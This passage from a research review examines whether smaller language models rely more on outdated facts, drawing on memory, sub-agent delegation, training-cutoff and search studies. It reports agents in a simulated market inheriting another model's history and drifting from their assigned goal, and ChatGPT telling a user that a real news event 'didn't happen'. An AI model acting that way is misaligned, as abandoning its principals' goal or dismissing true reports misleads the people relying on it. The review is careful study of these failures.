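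When the prompt gave no dates, leaving outdated statements in it lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B from 98.3% to 32.7%, and that of GLM-4.6, a larger model, from 97.9% to 68.4%. Adding the correct year to each statement nearly eliminated the difference between the models, with Qwen2.5 14B scoring 98.3% and GLM-4.6 scoring 95.7% even though the outdated statements were still there.

Without dates, Qwen2.5 14B's score dropped more than GLM-4.6's, which fits the claim about size. But those prompts contained little to show which team was current, so the low scores reflect missing evidence as well as poor judgement. In a related test, reversing the order of the statements changed Qwen2.5 14B's results substantially, which suggests it was often choosing by position. Murshed doesn't claim to know why the two models differ. They come from different developers, and GLM-4.6 could answer 24% of the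 questions without any statements, compared with 9% for Qwen2.5 14B.

### Changes that the user never announces

Users often don't tell an assistant that an old fact has stopped being true. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios in which the assistant has to work this out. For instance, a user whose home is in Seattle later talks about getting the electricity and water connected at a new flat in Portland. In harder cases, the new fact is about a different subject from the old one. For example, a user who cycles to work later breaks a leg, so the assistant should stop recommending the bicycle for now. The relevant conversations are mixed in with many unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

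Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each scenario. A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds. A misleading question assumes that it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. An ordinary request, such as help with this week's commute, mentions neither the old fact nor the new one but depends on the new one. The benchmark includes three pairs of models, each pair from a single developer and series. The table averages their scores across the easier and harder cases.

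| Model | Direct question | Misleading question | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.8% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 14.8% | 0.8% | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 33.0% | 1.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |

The larger or higher-tier model did better in every pair and on every type of question. This is reasonable evidence that larger models are better at noticing that a fact is out of date. It is weaker evidence about overconfidence, because a model can fail by missing the new fact in a very long history, and nobody asked the models how sure they were.

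The misleading questions are the closest test of acting on outdated information, because the user asks for help that makes sense only if the old fact is still true. Nearly every model failed on them. Qwen3.5-27B recognised the change in 59% of cases when asked directly but resisted the false assumption in only about 4%. Its larger size helped it identify outdated facts far more than it helped it correct users who relied on them.

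Size also doesn't predict scores across developers. Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.6% overall, well below Qwen3.5-9B, even though Chao and colleagues shortened its histories to fit its limits and kept the relevant conversations. The design of the memory system mattered more than size or developer. GPT-4o-mini, a small-tier model, scored 8.7% when it read the history itself and 68.0% with CUPMem, a prototype that decides which old memories are still valid whenever new information arrives. With CUPMem, it scored higher than Gemini-3.1-pro did without such a system. But CUPMem relies on a fixed list of the kinds of facts that can change, so it may do less well outside everyday personal topics.

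Gemini-3.1-pro's lead warrants some caution because Chao and colleagues used that model to write the test questions and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite to grade the answers. The grader agreed with human judgements 95.8% of the time, so a large bias is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

These scores also shouldn't be taken as the limit of what current models can do. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, later used the harder scenarios in a test where an agent rejoins a team after an absence. In a baseline without their memory filter, Gemini-3-flash scored 70.3% and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters, scored 28.3%. The different set-up prevents a direct comparison with the table, but a fast-tier model clearly beat a model with a large parameter count on the same test.

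### Notes that the model writes itself

In all the Qwen3 experiments, the model received a note it had not written, but deployed agents often have to write and update their own. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested whether larger models do this better, using 78 questions about facts that change during a conversation. In one condition, the model could read all the relevant conversations. In the other, it kept notes of at most 300 characters, rewrote them after each session, and answered from the notes alone.

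| Model | Full conversations | Own notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% | 19 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% | 27 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% | 15 points |

These results support Patel's conclusion that a bigger model doesn't close the gap. Size or generation may still help, since GPT-5.4 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini with notes. The two models' gaps differ by only three answers out of 78, which is too few to show whether the gap is shrinking.

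Patel found that most failures came from facts the model had lost or failed to update. Most of the errors weren't confident repetitions of old facts. For example, when asked where a person named Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about her, because its notes no longer included the fact. Only a failure to update can leave an old value for the model to act on, and the overall scores don't separate those failures from lost facts.

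In a smaller test of only 25 questions, giving GPT-4.1-mini more space for notes didn't help. Its accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the conversations became 24 times longer, and it stayed at 28% when the notes could grow in proportion. Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, answered 9.0% of questions correctly from its own notes, compared with 57.7% for GPT-4.1-mini under the same automatic scoring. Training on invented conversations raised the 3B model's score to 16.7%, an improvement of six questions in a single training run.

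### Choosing whether to look

In the memory study, the model always sees the current record as fixed text, but an agent with access to a real calendar has to decide to open it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six stored memories and let them check the sources of two before choosing a business action. One memory advised against a certain discount, but a newer record had withdrawn that advice. The main experiment used six models, including Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

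The models checked the memory about the discount in about one case in five, and made the choice that fitted the withdrawn advice in 77.3% of cases. When the experimenter made sure that one of the two checks covered this memory, that rate fell to 3.3%. The intervention helped all six models, so the problem occurred in both high-tier and low-tier models. However, the intervention relied on the experimenter knowing which memory was out of date, which a deployed agent wouldn't know.

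The models' weakness here appears to differ from the one with the falsely dated notes. They seldom chose to look at the current record, but they nearly always followed it once they had seen it. The outdated memory was a warning, so relying on it made the models too cautious about the discount. A study that counts only how often models rely on stale information therefore can't show that they were too willing to act.

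## Sub-agents that inherit a conclusion already withdrawn

In Nakayashiki's experiment, the current record stated the new position outright. Agents often face a harder case, in which the prompt contains an old conclusion and some raw evidence, and the model has to work out from the evidence that the conclusion no longer holds. Hu and Ramachandran tested this case in their delegation study, in which a parent agent hands a task to a child agent.

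The delegation study uses the same four Qwen3 models as the memory study, plus a fifth with 14 billion parameters in the main test. Its main result is some of the clearest evidence that smaller models rely more on stale information, but one of its control experiments tightly limits that result.

### Three ways of handing over a task

In one task, the child sees a list of expenses and has to say which category is highest. Groceries has entries of $40 and $30, and Dining has $50, $25 and $40, so Dining is highest, at $115 to $70. When the list held only the first Dining entry, Groceries led by $70 to $50. A parent that noted "Groceries is highest" at that point was right, but the later entries made the note out of date.

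The researchers compared three policies for what the child receives.

| Policy | What the child receives |
|---|---|
| Reset | The expenses only |
| Selective | The expenses and one correct note ("Dining leads") |
| Full | The expenses, the correct note and between 1 and 32 copies of the old note ("Groceries is highest") |

The expenses alone are enough to answer the question, and the same is true of every task in the study. Missing information therefore can't explain a sub-agent's wrong answer under the Full policy. The sub-agent picks from a fixed list containing the right answer, the withdrawn one and other wrong answers. Thinking mode was off and replies were limited to 40 tokens, so the models had little room to write out a sum.

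Half of the tasks involve addition and half counting. The researchers tried other kinds but rejected them, because a model's accuracy must have room to fall and to rise. On a scheduling task, for instance, the 0.6B model scored 19% from the evidence alone and the 1.7B model scored 97%. The selection is reasonable, but it leaves only two narrow kinds of arithmetic that these models find moderately hard.

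### Results with 32 copies of the old conclusion

The first column of figures shows how often each model chose the withdrawn answer under the Reset policy, when it had never seen the old note.

| Model | Chose the old answer without the note | Chose it with 32 copies | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 26% | 45% | 0 points |
| 1.7B | 27% | 51% | −19 points |
| 4B | 17% | 3% | +15 points |
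| 8B | 15% | 2% | +13 points |

The 14B model never chose the old answer and gained 20 points.

Reliance is high in the two smallest models and close to zero in the other three, rather than declining steadily with size. The pattern was similar in the memory study when Hu and Ramachandran stored the old and correct values side by side. Even without notes, the two smallest models would have picked the withdrawn answer by mistake about a quarter of the time. The 32 copies raised that rate by 19 points for the 0.6B model and 24 for the 1.7B model. The 4B and 8B models chose the old answer less often than they did with no notes, because the correct note had fixed their arithmetic mistakes.

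The 1.7B model's results here don't fit guessing between two stored values, which could explain the small models' 50% rate in the memory study. With a single copy of the old note, its accuracy was about 90%, so it can have followed the note in at most one case in ten. With more copies, its net gain from the notes fell from 24 points with one copy to 6 with four, then became a loss of 4 points with eight and 19 with thirty-two. Only the 19-point loss is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 4B and 8B models still gained 13 and 14 points with 128 copies.

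### The benefit and the penalty

The Full policy does two things at once, since it adds a correct note and a pile of old ones. The Selective policy makes it possible to separate them:

reuse benefit = accuracy under Selective − accuracy under Reset

stale penalty = accuracy under Selective − accuracy under Full

net change = reuse benefit − stale penalty

For the 1.7B model, the correct note raised accuracy from 66% to 97%, a benefit of 0.31. Adding 32 copies of the old note brought it down to 47%, a penalty of 0.50. The net change is 0.31 − 0.50 = −0.19, the 19-point loss in the table above. The same calculation for all four models gives:

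| Model | Reset | Selective | Full, 32 copies | Benefit | Penalty | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 53% | 83% | 53% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 66% | 97% | 47% | 0.31 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 4B | 82% | 100% | 97% | 0.18 | 0.03 | +0.15 |
| 8B | 85% | 100% | 98% | 0.15 | 0.02 | +0.13 |

The smallest model shows no net harm because the correct note happened to add as much accuracy as the old ones removed. Under the Full policy, it scored 53% and the 1.7B model scored 47%, a difference of only 6 points. The other 13 points of the gap in net change arise because the 1.7B model could already do more of the sums unaided, so it had more correct answers to lose.

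The researchers call the range of ability in which notes do net harm a "danger band". Only the 1.7B model falls inside it, with the others on either side. One model is weak evidence for what the name implies, that models of middling ability are especially at risk. The harm was also limited to one of the two kinds of task, as the 1.7B model lost 38 points on adding up and none on counting.

### Controls

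To check whether the 1.7B model's loss came from the length of the prompt rather than the content of the notes, the researchers replaced the 32 old notes with other text on 40 of the tasks. The model scored 33 points above its Reset accuracy with neutral filler of the same length, and 36 points above with 32 correct notes. Both figures are close to the benefit of the correct note alone, so length and repetition did not lower accuracy by themselves. The old notes lowered accuracy by a net 15 points on these tasks, and reworded versions lowered it by 11, although the interval for the reworded notes just includes zero.

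The effect of the old notes depended heavily on their position in the prompt. With the notes in their usual place at the end, the 1.7B model lost 15 points. It gained 14 when the researchers moved them to the start, and lost 3 when they split the copies between the two positions. The 4B model gained at least 12 points in every arrangement. The harm to the 1.7B model therefore depends on the withdrawn conclusion appearing after the correct one, the reverse of the order in which a parent would write them. The researchers argue that a parent may keep a scratchpad and hand over its latest state. An out-of-date scratchpad could put the withdrawn conclusion last, but a plain record of the conversation would end with the correction.

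Another possibility is that small models follow old notes simply because the tasks are harder for them. To test this, the researchers varied the difficulty of the counting task over eight levels, with 120 tasks at each, so that models of different sizes could have about the same accuracy from the evidence alone.

| Accuracy from the evidence alone | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| About 86% | 1.7B, easy version: −9 points | 4B, hard version: +14 points |
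| About 70% | 1.7B, medium version: −12 points | 8B, very hard version: +27 points |

Within each pair, the correct note helped both models almost equally, so the difference lies in the penalty. In the first pair, the penalty was 23 points for the 1.7B model and zero for the 4B model. In the second, it was 40 points for the smaller model and 2 for the larger. Difficulty alone can't explain why the larger models chose the withdrawn answer in at most 3% of cases at every level, even on versions where they got most answers wrong without help.

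On the easiest version of this test, the smallest model (0.6B) scored 83% unaided and lost 13 points under the Full policy. On the hardest version, it scored 29% unaided and gained 9 points. The policy can lower the 0.6B model's accuracy, as it does the 1.7B model's, when its unaided accuracy is high enough, so the "danger band" covers small models on tasks they can mostly do rather than mid-sized models.

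The three Llama models showed the same trend, but more weakly. With eight copies of the old note, the 1B, 3B and 8B models chose the withdrawn answer in 33%, 26% and 22% of cases, a much gentler decline than in Qwen3. On the counting tasks, the notes significantly lowered the 1B model's score at several difficulty levels and the 3B model's score only at the easiest, by 3 points. They never significantly lowered the 8B model's score on those tasks, but it lost 14 points on a medium-difficulty version of the adding task. So an 8B model isn't reliably safe, even with a correct note in the prompt.

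The researchers also adapted 100 questions each from MuSiQue and HotpotQA, two existing question sets that require combining facts from several passages. From smallest to largest, the four Qwen3 models chose the answer in the old notes in 60%, 38%, 38% and 27% of cases on MuSiQue, and in 26%, 6%, 4% and 2% on HotpotQA. Reliance on the notes fell with size on both sets, but no model had a significant net loss of correct answers. HotpotQA's answers usually appear in one of the passages, so there is little reason to take one from the notes. On MuSiQue, the small models got so few answers right without the notes that they had few correct answers to lose. In both sets, the notes attributed a wrong answer to an earlier step and the facts had not changed since, so these results concern inherited mistakes rather than stale information in the strict sense.

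### A live handoff

In the tests so far, the researchers wrote the notes themselves. They also ran 60 of the adding tasks with notes written by a real parent, which was always the same model as the child. The parent first received the expenses without the largest entry in the winning category, so another category appeared to lead. It wrote a note with running totals, then received the missing entry and wrote a corrected note. The child received both notes, with the first repeated up to 32 times.

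The 1.7B model lost 43 points of accuracy with 32 copies and 17 points with one. The other three models showed no significant change. One copy lowered accuracy more than in the main test, probably because the parent's note contained full totals and looked like finished work. When the parent passed on only a brief remark without totals, no model lost accuracy.

Much of the 43-point loss has a cause other than stale information. The 1.7B parent drew the early conclusion and then corrected it in only half of the tasks, and in that half the child lost 26 points. In the other half, the child worked from notes that were wrong from the start or that the parent had failed to correct, and the loss there must therefore have been about 60 points. The 4B and 8B parents got both steps right in more than 80% of tasks, and in those tasks their children gained 13 and 14 points. The 0.6B parent did so in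 only 5%, or three tasks, so the live test provides almost no evidence about the smallest model. The comparison between sizes is only rough, because the researchers chose these subsets after seeing the results and the subsets contain different tasks for each model.

A small parent therefore adds its own problem, because it is less likely to detect that its first conclusion no longer holds. The live test can't separate this effect from the child's tendency to follow the note, since the same model always filled both roles.

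### When no correct note accompanies the old one

In all these tests, the Full policy gave the child the right answer in a note alongside the wrong one. The researchers also removed the correct note and left the evidence and the 32 old notes in place.

| Model | Accuracy from the evidence alone | Accuracy with old notes only | Stale-value reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 55% | 22% | 69% |
| 1.7B | 64% | 1% | 97% |
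| 4B | 85% | 10% | 90% |
| 8B | 84% | 6% | 94% |

The larger models no longer resisted the old notes. The 8B model could solve 84% of the tasks from the list of expenses, but it followed the old notes in 94% of cases even though the list was still in its prompt. Its accuracy fell by 78 percentage points, the largest drop of any model. The smallest model had the smallest drop, at 33 points.

The researchers conclude that the 4B and 8B models had earlier avoided the withdrawn conclusion by comparing two notes rather than by redoing the calculation. This fits the memory study, in which the larger models ignored a plain, old note when a calendar entry stated the current room. Size helped the Qwen3 models choose the better of two stated answers, but it did not make them check a single stated answer against evidence that contradicted it.

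In practice, this makes the parent agent's habits more important than the child's size, at least within this range. If the parent rejects a conclusion without writing down the new one, the child gets this kind of prompt.

The result doesn't establish a general inability to check, because the figures are for 32 copies of the note, and a single mention might have less effect. The models also had to answer almost immediately. The 1.7B model still lost accuracy with thinking mode on, but that test included the correct note, so it doesn't show whether a larger model with time to add up the expenses would reject the old conclusion if that note were missing.

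### How far the results carry over

The closest practical match to the study is a fork, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the parent's conversation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a fork receives the whole history and runs on the same model as its parent. Other sub-agents start with a fresh context and a message from the parent that describes the task. Anthropic suggests sending some sub-agent work to cheaper models such as Haiku to control costs. A small sub-agent with a large parent model would therefore normally receive a short message rather than the full history. That message could still contain a withdrawn conclusion, but probably not 32 copies of it. A Haiku sub-agent can also start a fork, which runs on Haiku by default. In that case a small model does receive a full history, but a model of its own size wrote most of it.

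A fork's history is also in chronological order, so a correction would normally come after the mistake. The 1.7B model gained accuracy when the old notes came first, so the 19-point loss is a poor estimate for an ordinary fork. A long session in which the parent restates an old plan after correcting it could resemble the test more closely.

OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, likewise recommends a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, for lighter sub-agent work. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user who had Codex examine its own source code reported that sub-agents inherit the parent's retained conversation by default. OpenAI doesn't confirm this in the thread, but if it is right, developers who choose a cheaper model for sub-agents could have a small model reading a large model's full history. The delegation study didn't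 test that pairing.

The largest model in the study has 14 billion parameters and was included only in the main test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested bigger models in *Inherited Goal Drift*, but they studied inherited goals instead of inherited facts. They told agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini gradually drifted from the profit goal over 30 steps, and other models, most of them from 2025, then continued from its history for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash had kept to the goal when they ran the simulation from the start, but they drifted after inheriting this history. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. GPT-5-mini, a small-tier model, therefore corrected a weaker agent's drift that a model with 235 billion parameters continued.

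A second experiment by Menon and colleagues is closer to stale information, because the instruction expired. The agent had to cut emissions until it passed a threshold and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini again acted first, and the newer models took over from it ten steps after the switch was due. In the longer version of this test, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to the right goal within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the new goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they kept the old environmental holdings. GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5-mini, which fits the claim about size, but the two experiments together don't give a consistent order. Each used only ten runs per model, and the models differ in training as well as size.

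Like the memory study, the delegation study didn't measure confidence, and the sub-agent couldn't ask its parent which note was current. The 8B model relied on old notes 94% of the time, even though the evidence against them was visible to it. This is a serious failure, but it doesn't show that the model was overconfident.

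## Answering from training knowledge that has gone out of date

In January 2026, a few hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *WIRED* magazine asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* quotes more of the answer, in which ChatGPT attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture and wrote that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

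Here the outdated information came from training, whereas in the memory and delegation studies it was in the prompt. ChatGPT also contradicted a user who had the current fact, while in *STALE* most models went along with users who assumed an outdated one.

The case is an example of the failure, but it can't show whether model size matters. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes *WIRED* as using the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so there was no small model to compare with a large one from the same developer. Claude and Gemini didn't make the mistake that morning, so models with old training data can avoid it, although Marcus argues that language models are inevitably stuck in the past. When Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later, OpenAI had apparently fixed the problem.

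ChatGPT's reply combined three failures. The model lacked the new fact, didn't allow for the possibility that anything had changed, and rejected the only evidence it had, which was the user's word. Model size could affect each of these failures differently.

### What a training cutoff leaves out

People keep using a model long after its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. *Re-Search* (2026) lists the cutoffs of six models in use this year, which range from June 2024 for gpt-oss-120b to August 2025 for GPT-5.4. By October 2026, gpt-oss-120b's knowledge was 28 months old and GPT-5.4's was 14 months old.

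Training cutoff dates are approximate. DeepSeek puts the latest data for its V4-Flash model at about May 2025, but an outside audit estimated an effective cutoff of July. Cutoffs can also differ between models released together. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-5's cutoff as September 2024 and GPT-5-mini's as May 2024. The smaller model may therefore do worse on recent events simply because its training text ends four months earlier.

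Unless the prompt gives today's date, a model has to guess it from what it learned in training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests this guess indirectly by asking for the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. A model that answers "PyeongChang" is behaving as if the year were between 2018 and 2021.

Knowing the date isn't enough, because most facts don't change in any given month. An old answer can also be right by luck. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the latest Emmy award for best drama series. *Succession* was the most recent winner at the time, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could answer correctly without knowing about the later award. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on facts that changed after mid-February 2026, later than any of the models' cutoffs. GPT-5.6 Luna still answered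 24 of 103 open questions about these facts correctly without searching.

Many assistants can now search the web, but the model often decides whether to do so. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces instructions that tell a model to browse whenever it is "remotely uncertain if your knowledge is up-to-date and complete". That rule doesn't trigger a search when the model is confident in what it knows. The same instructions also require a search for certain topics, including politics, regardless of the model's confidence.

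Newer products can still give outdated answers even when they have search. In an informal test around September 2026, Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* found that Claude, with search switched on, still named the iPhone 17 as Apple's newest phone after Apple had announced the iPhone 18 Pro. ChatGPT and Gemini answered correctly. The test put one question to one version of each assistant, so it is no more informative about model size than the Maduro case.

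### Not knowing the new fact

A classic 2023 study by Vu and colleagues tested whether larger models do better on changing facts. They wrote a question set called FreshQA, with 125 test questions for each of several types, and gave it to models with 770 million to 540 billion parameters that couldn't search. The table shows the share of questions Google's PaLM models answered correctly when the prompt included five example questions with answers. An answer counted as correct only if everything in it was accurate.

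| How often the answer changes | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never | 23.0% | 31.7% | 54.0% |
| Over several years | 9.6% | 15.2% | 19.2% |
| Within about a year | 0.8% | 3.2% | 5.6% |

Vu and colleagues describe the results on fast-changing facts as flat. The bottom row rises only from one correct answer to seven, and without the example questions the three models scored 0.8%, 1.6% and 0.8%. Scale helped far more with facts that stay the same. We would expect this, since extra parameters can't store a fact that wasn't in the training text.

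The flat result doesn't show that small and large models were equally overconfident. FreshQA gives no credit for an outdated answer or a refusal, so a model that always guesses and one that always declines could both score near zero.

More recent models do show differences by size. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models at high reasoning effort on questions with fast-changing answers from FreshQA, SealQA and a third set. The table shows four pairs of models, each pair from one developer.

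| Smaller and larger model | Smaller, no search | Larger, no search | Smaller, with search | Larger, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash and Pro | 29.2% | 34.0% | 50.7% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 25.0% | 26.4% | 51.4% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 48.6% | 58.3% | 70.1% |

The larger model scored higher without search in every pair. However, the percentages imply a set of only 144 questions, so Opus beat Sonnet by just two answers. Larger models could be better at working out a likely answer, or they could have later training cutoffs, and the scores don't separate these explanations.

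Search made more difference than size in the three commercial pairs, where the smaller model with search beat the larger one without it. But the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained only about 4 points from search, compared with 13 for the 32-billion-parameter version, so a very small model may not be able to use what it finds.

The researchers' answer keys also went out of date. Hu and colleagues checked the keys by hand, and 76% of the errors they found were answers that had changed since the keys were written.

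### Not suspecting a change

A model that doesn't know a new fact can still search for it or decline to answer. In FreshQA, an early comparison, GPT-4 declined 60% of the fast-changing questions and the older ChatGPT model declined 16%, although both had access to the current date. This fits the claim that weaker models are more willing to answer, but OpenAI hasn't published either model's size, and the two also differ in training. *AbstentionBench* found almost no such difference between Llama models of different sizes, though outdated facts were only one of the categories it tested.

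Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested whether commercial models search before answering questions about recent events. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions on well-known facts and 200 based on news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, which was after the models' training cutoffs as far as they could tell. Each question included a "not enough information" option, and the models could use their developer's search tool.

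GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and on only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions. On the 152 where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, answered correctly 42 times and answered incorrectly 20 times. It often seemed to detect that it lacked the information but didn't use the tool that could have supplied it. Counting missed searches alone would confuse this problem with overconfidence.

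The prompts for Mistral Small and Grok 4 Fast included an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts, but a software error left it out of GPT-5 mini's prompt. Grok 4 Fast still searched on 90% of the news questions, so the instruction can't fully explain Mistral's low search rate.

All three models searched more often when the question contained a year or a word such as "recent". GPT-5 mini searched 98% of the time with such a cue and 82% without one. The rates were 99% and 77% for Grok 4 Fast, and 34% and 2% for Mistral Small. *WIRED*'s question about Maduro had no such cue.

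Pathirage and Srijomkwan draw no conclusion about size, and couldn't have, because all five models they tested, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, come from the smaller or faster end of their developers' ranges. The search records for those two were also unreliable. The results do show that a small-tier model can search carefully. But most of the questions concern new events, such as a one-day fall in the price of a precious metal in New Delhi, so the models had no older answer to give, and noticing that a remembered answer is out of date is probably harder.

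Developers also want models to contradict users who are wrong. FreshQA includes questions with false premises, such as which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, where he wasn't allowed to play. A model gets credit only if it points out the mistake. ChatGPT did so on 42.7% of these questions under the strict scoring, while PaLM rarely did at any size. But a model that is good at correcting false premises and treats its old knowledge as current will also "correct" a user who reports real news. This may have contributed to the Maduro reply, though a single exchange can't confirm it.

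As of October 2026, there is no clean measurement of whether larger models are more likely than smaller ones to suspect that a fact has changed when they have only their training to go on. *STALE* found that larger models noticed changes more often, but in its tests the new fact appeared somewhere in the conversation.

### Accepting or rejecting the evidence

Once a search or a user supplies a newer fact, the model has to choose between that fact and what it remembers. *ConflictBank* (2024) measured this choice in twelve models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using questions that each model could already answer correctly. The prompt then included text that supported a different, invented answer. The measure was:

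memorisation ratio = answers that follow memory ÷ (answers that follow memory + answers that follow the contradicting text)

When the prompt contained only text that contradicted a model's memory, every model followed the text more often than its memory. When the prompt also contained text that agreed with memory, every model followed memory more than half the time. The trend with size appeared in this second setting. In the Llama 2 series, the rate of following memory fell by about 5 points from 7 to 13 billion parameters and by another 6 from 13 to 70 billion. The gap was wider when the contradicting text came last, with the 7-billion-parameter model following memory 56% of the time and the 70-billion one 39%.

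The researchers call the larger models "more susceptible", which is fair here because the contradicting texts were false. But the items that represent change over time contain invented future facts rather than old ones, such as a report that the actress Anne Hathaway won a Hugo Award for science fiction in April 2033. A model that follows such a text is accepting what looks like an update. Accepting a true report would be correct, and ChatGPT failed to do that in January 2026.

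Whether yielding to supplied text helps therefore depends on how often that text is more current than the model's memory. Suppose the two disagree and exactly one of them is right. Let q be the share of cases in which the supplied text is right, and y the share in which the model follows it. Then:

accuracy = y × q + (1 − y) × (1 − q)

In an invented example, a large model follows retrieved text in 90% of the cases where it conflicts with the model's memory, and a small model does so in 60%. With a good news search, where the text is right in 80% of conflicts, the large model scores 74% and the small one 56%. With a store of old web pages, where the text is right in only 30%, the large model scores 34% and the small one 46%. The large model scores higher only when the text is right in more than half of conflicts. A model that could tell current text from old text would score higher than either.

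*SealQA* shows that search results can make the same model more accurate on recent questions and less accurate on older ones. Pham and colleagues wrote questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results, some of them outdated. Putting Google results into the prompt of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, raised its accuracy on questions about 2025 from 0% to 5.4%, but lowered it from 35.6% to 14.8% on questions whose answers dated from before 2024. The search results led the model to give wrong answers to many older questions it had answered correctly without them.

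The next table shows how search changed accuracy on the 254 questions of the larger SealQA set, for pairs from one developer.

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller, without → with search | Larger, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | 9.1% → 13.4% | 11.8% → 15.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 | 13.8% → 11.8% | 15.0% → 20.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 2.7% → 7.8% | 10.6% → 16.9% |
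| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 | 16.9% → 60.2% | 37.8% → 63.8% |

The GPT-4.1 pair supports the claim best. Both models have the same cutoff and used ChatGPT's built-in search, which lowered the smaller model's accuracy and raised the larger one's. The GPT-4o models also share a cutoff, but the smaller one gained slightly more from search. The GPT-5 models did far better than the rest, and search nearly closed the gap between the two. But Pham and colleagues tested those two after publishing the questions, and they warn that the models may have had access to the answers.

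Pham and colleagues say accuracy doesn't consistently rise with model size. Much of their evidence comes from a harder set of 111 questions, which they chose because several models had failed all of them, so many scores are zero regardless of model size. In the table, the larger model scored higher in all four pairs. The scores count only correct answers, so they don't show how many wrong answers were outdated or how confident the models were.

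The newer study by Hu and colleagues examined more closely why models fail after a search. When a model got a question wrong, the researchers reran it with only the pages that contained the answer. If it then succeeded, they added the other search results back and attributed a second failure to those results misleading the model. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning after the search caused more failures than the search itself, mainly because of conflicting pages. Strong models therefore still had this problem in 2026, but the diagnosis covered only these two and can't show whether smaller models are easier to mislead.

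Hu and colleagues also found that in two earlier test sets, including one from *SealQA*, nearly all the misleading pages were older than the correct one. A model could therefore score well on these sets by always choosing the newest page, but that rule fails on falsely dated notes like those in the memory study.

In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) varied the age of the search results available to agents. The agents filled in missing words in the abstracts of well-known scientific papers, using a Google search that returned nothing from after a set date. That date was three years before the paper's publication, the year of publication, or three years after. The researchers compared each completed abstract with the original and report that the search date mattered less for more capable models.

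The three models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, belong to different generations, so this isn't a clean test of size. Limiting a search to results from before a paper appeared also mostly removes information rather than supplying facts that have since changed. When a search found little, the agents could use knowledge from their training, and a stronger model may have retained more about these famous papers.

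In another part of the study, the agents could choose among search tools that each covered a single year. By default they picked the latest year. Telling them to reason step by step about which year was relevant raised the similarity score of GPT-4-turbo's abstracts for papers from 2015 from 0.78 to 0.86, but lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's from 0.79 to 0.61. Instructions meant to make a model more careful about dates may therefore work only if the model is fairly capable.

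None of these size comparisons measures how often a model rejects a true, current report because it conflicts with older training data. *ConflictBank* comes closest, but its reports are invented and its models date from 2024 or earlier. *Retrieved but Not Read* is better suited to such a test. It pairs real facts that changed after the models' cutoffs with control facts that didn't, and for 223 of the changed facts it gives every model the same ten search results. Running several sizes of one model family on those questions would show whether smaller models keep giving the old answers more often.

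## Whether small models are more overconfident in general

Most tests on outdated information recorded which value a model acted on, not how confident it was. The claim that small models are more overconfident when acting on such information therefore relies on a broader premise, that they are more overconfident in general. Researchers have tested this premise directly, mostly with trivia, reasoning and coding tasks that have little to do with outdated facts.

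### Similar confidence, unequal accuracy

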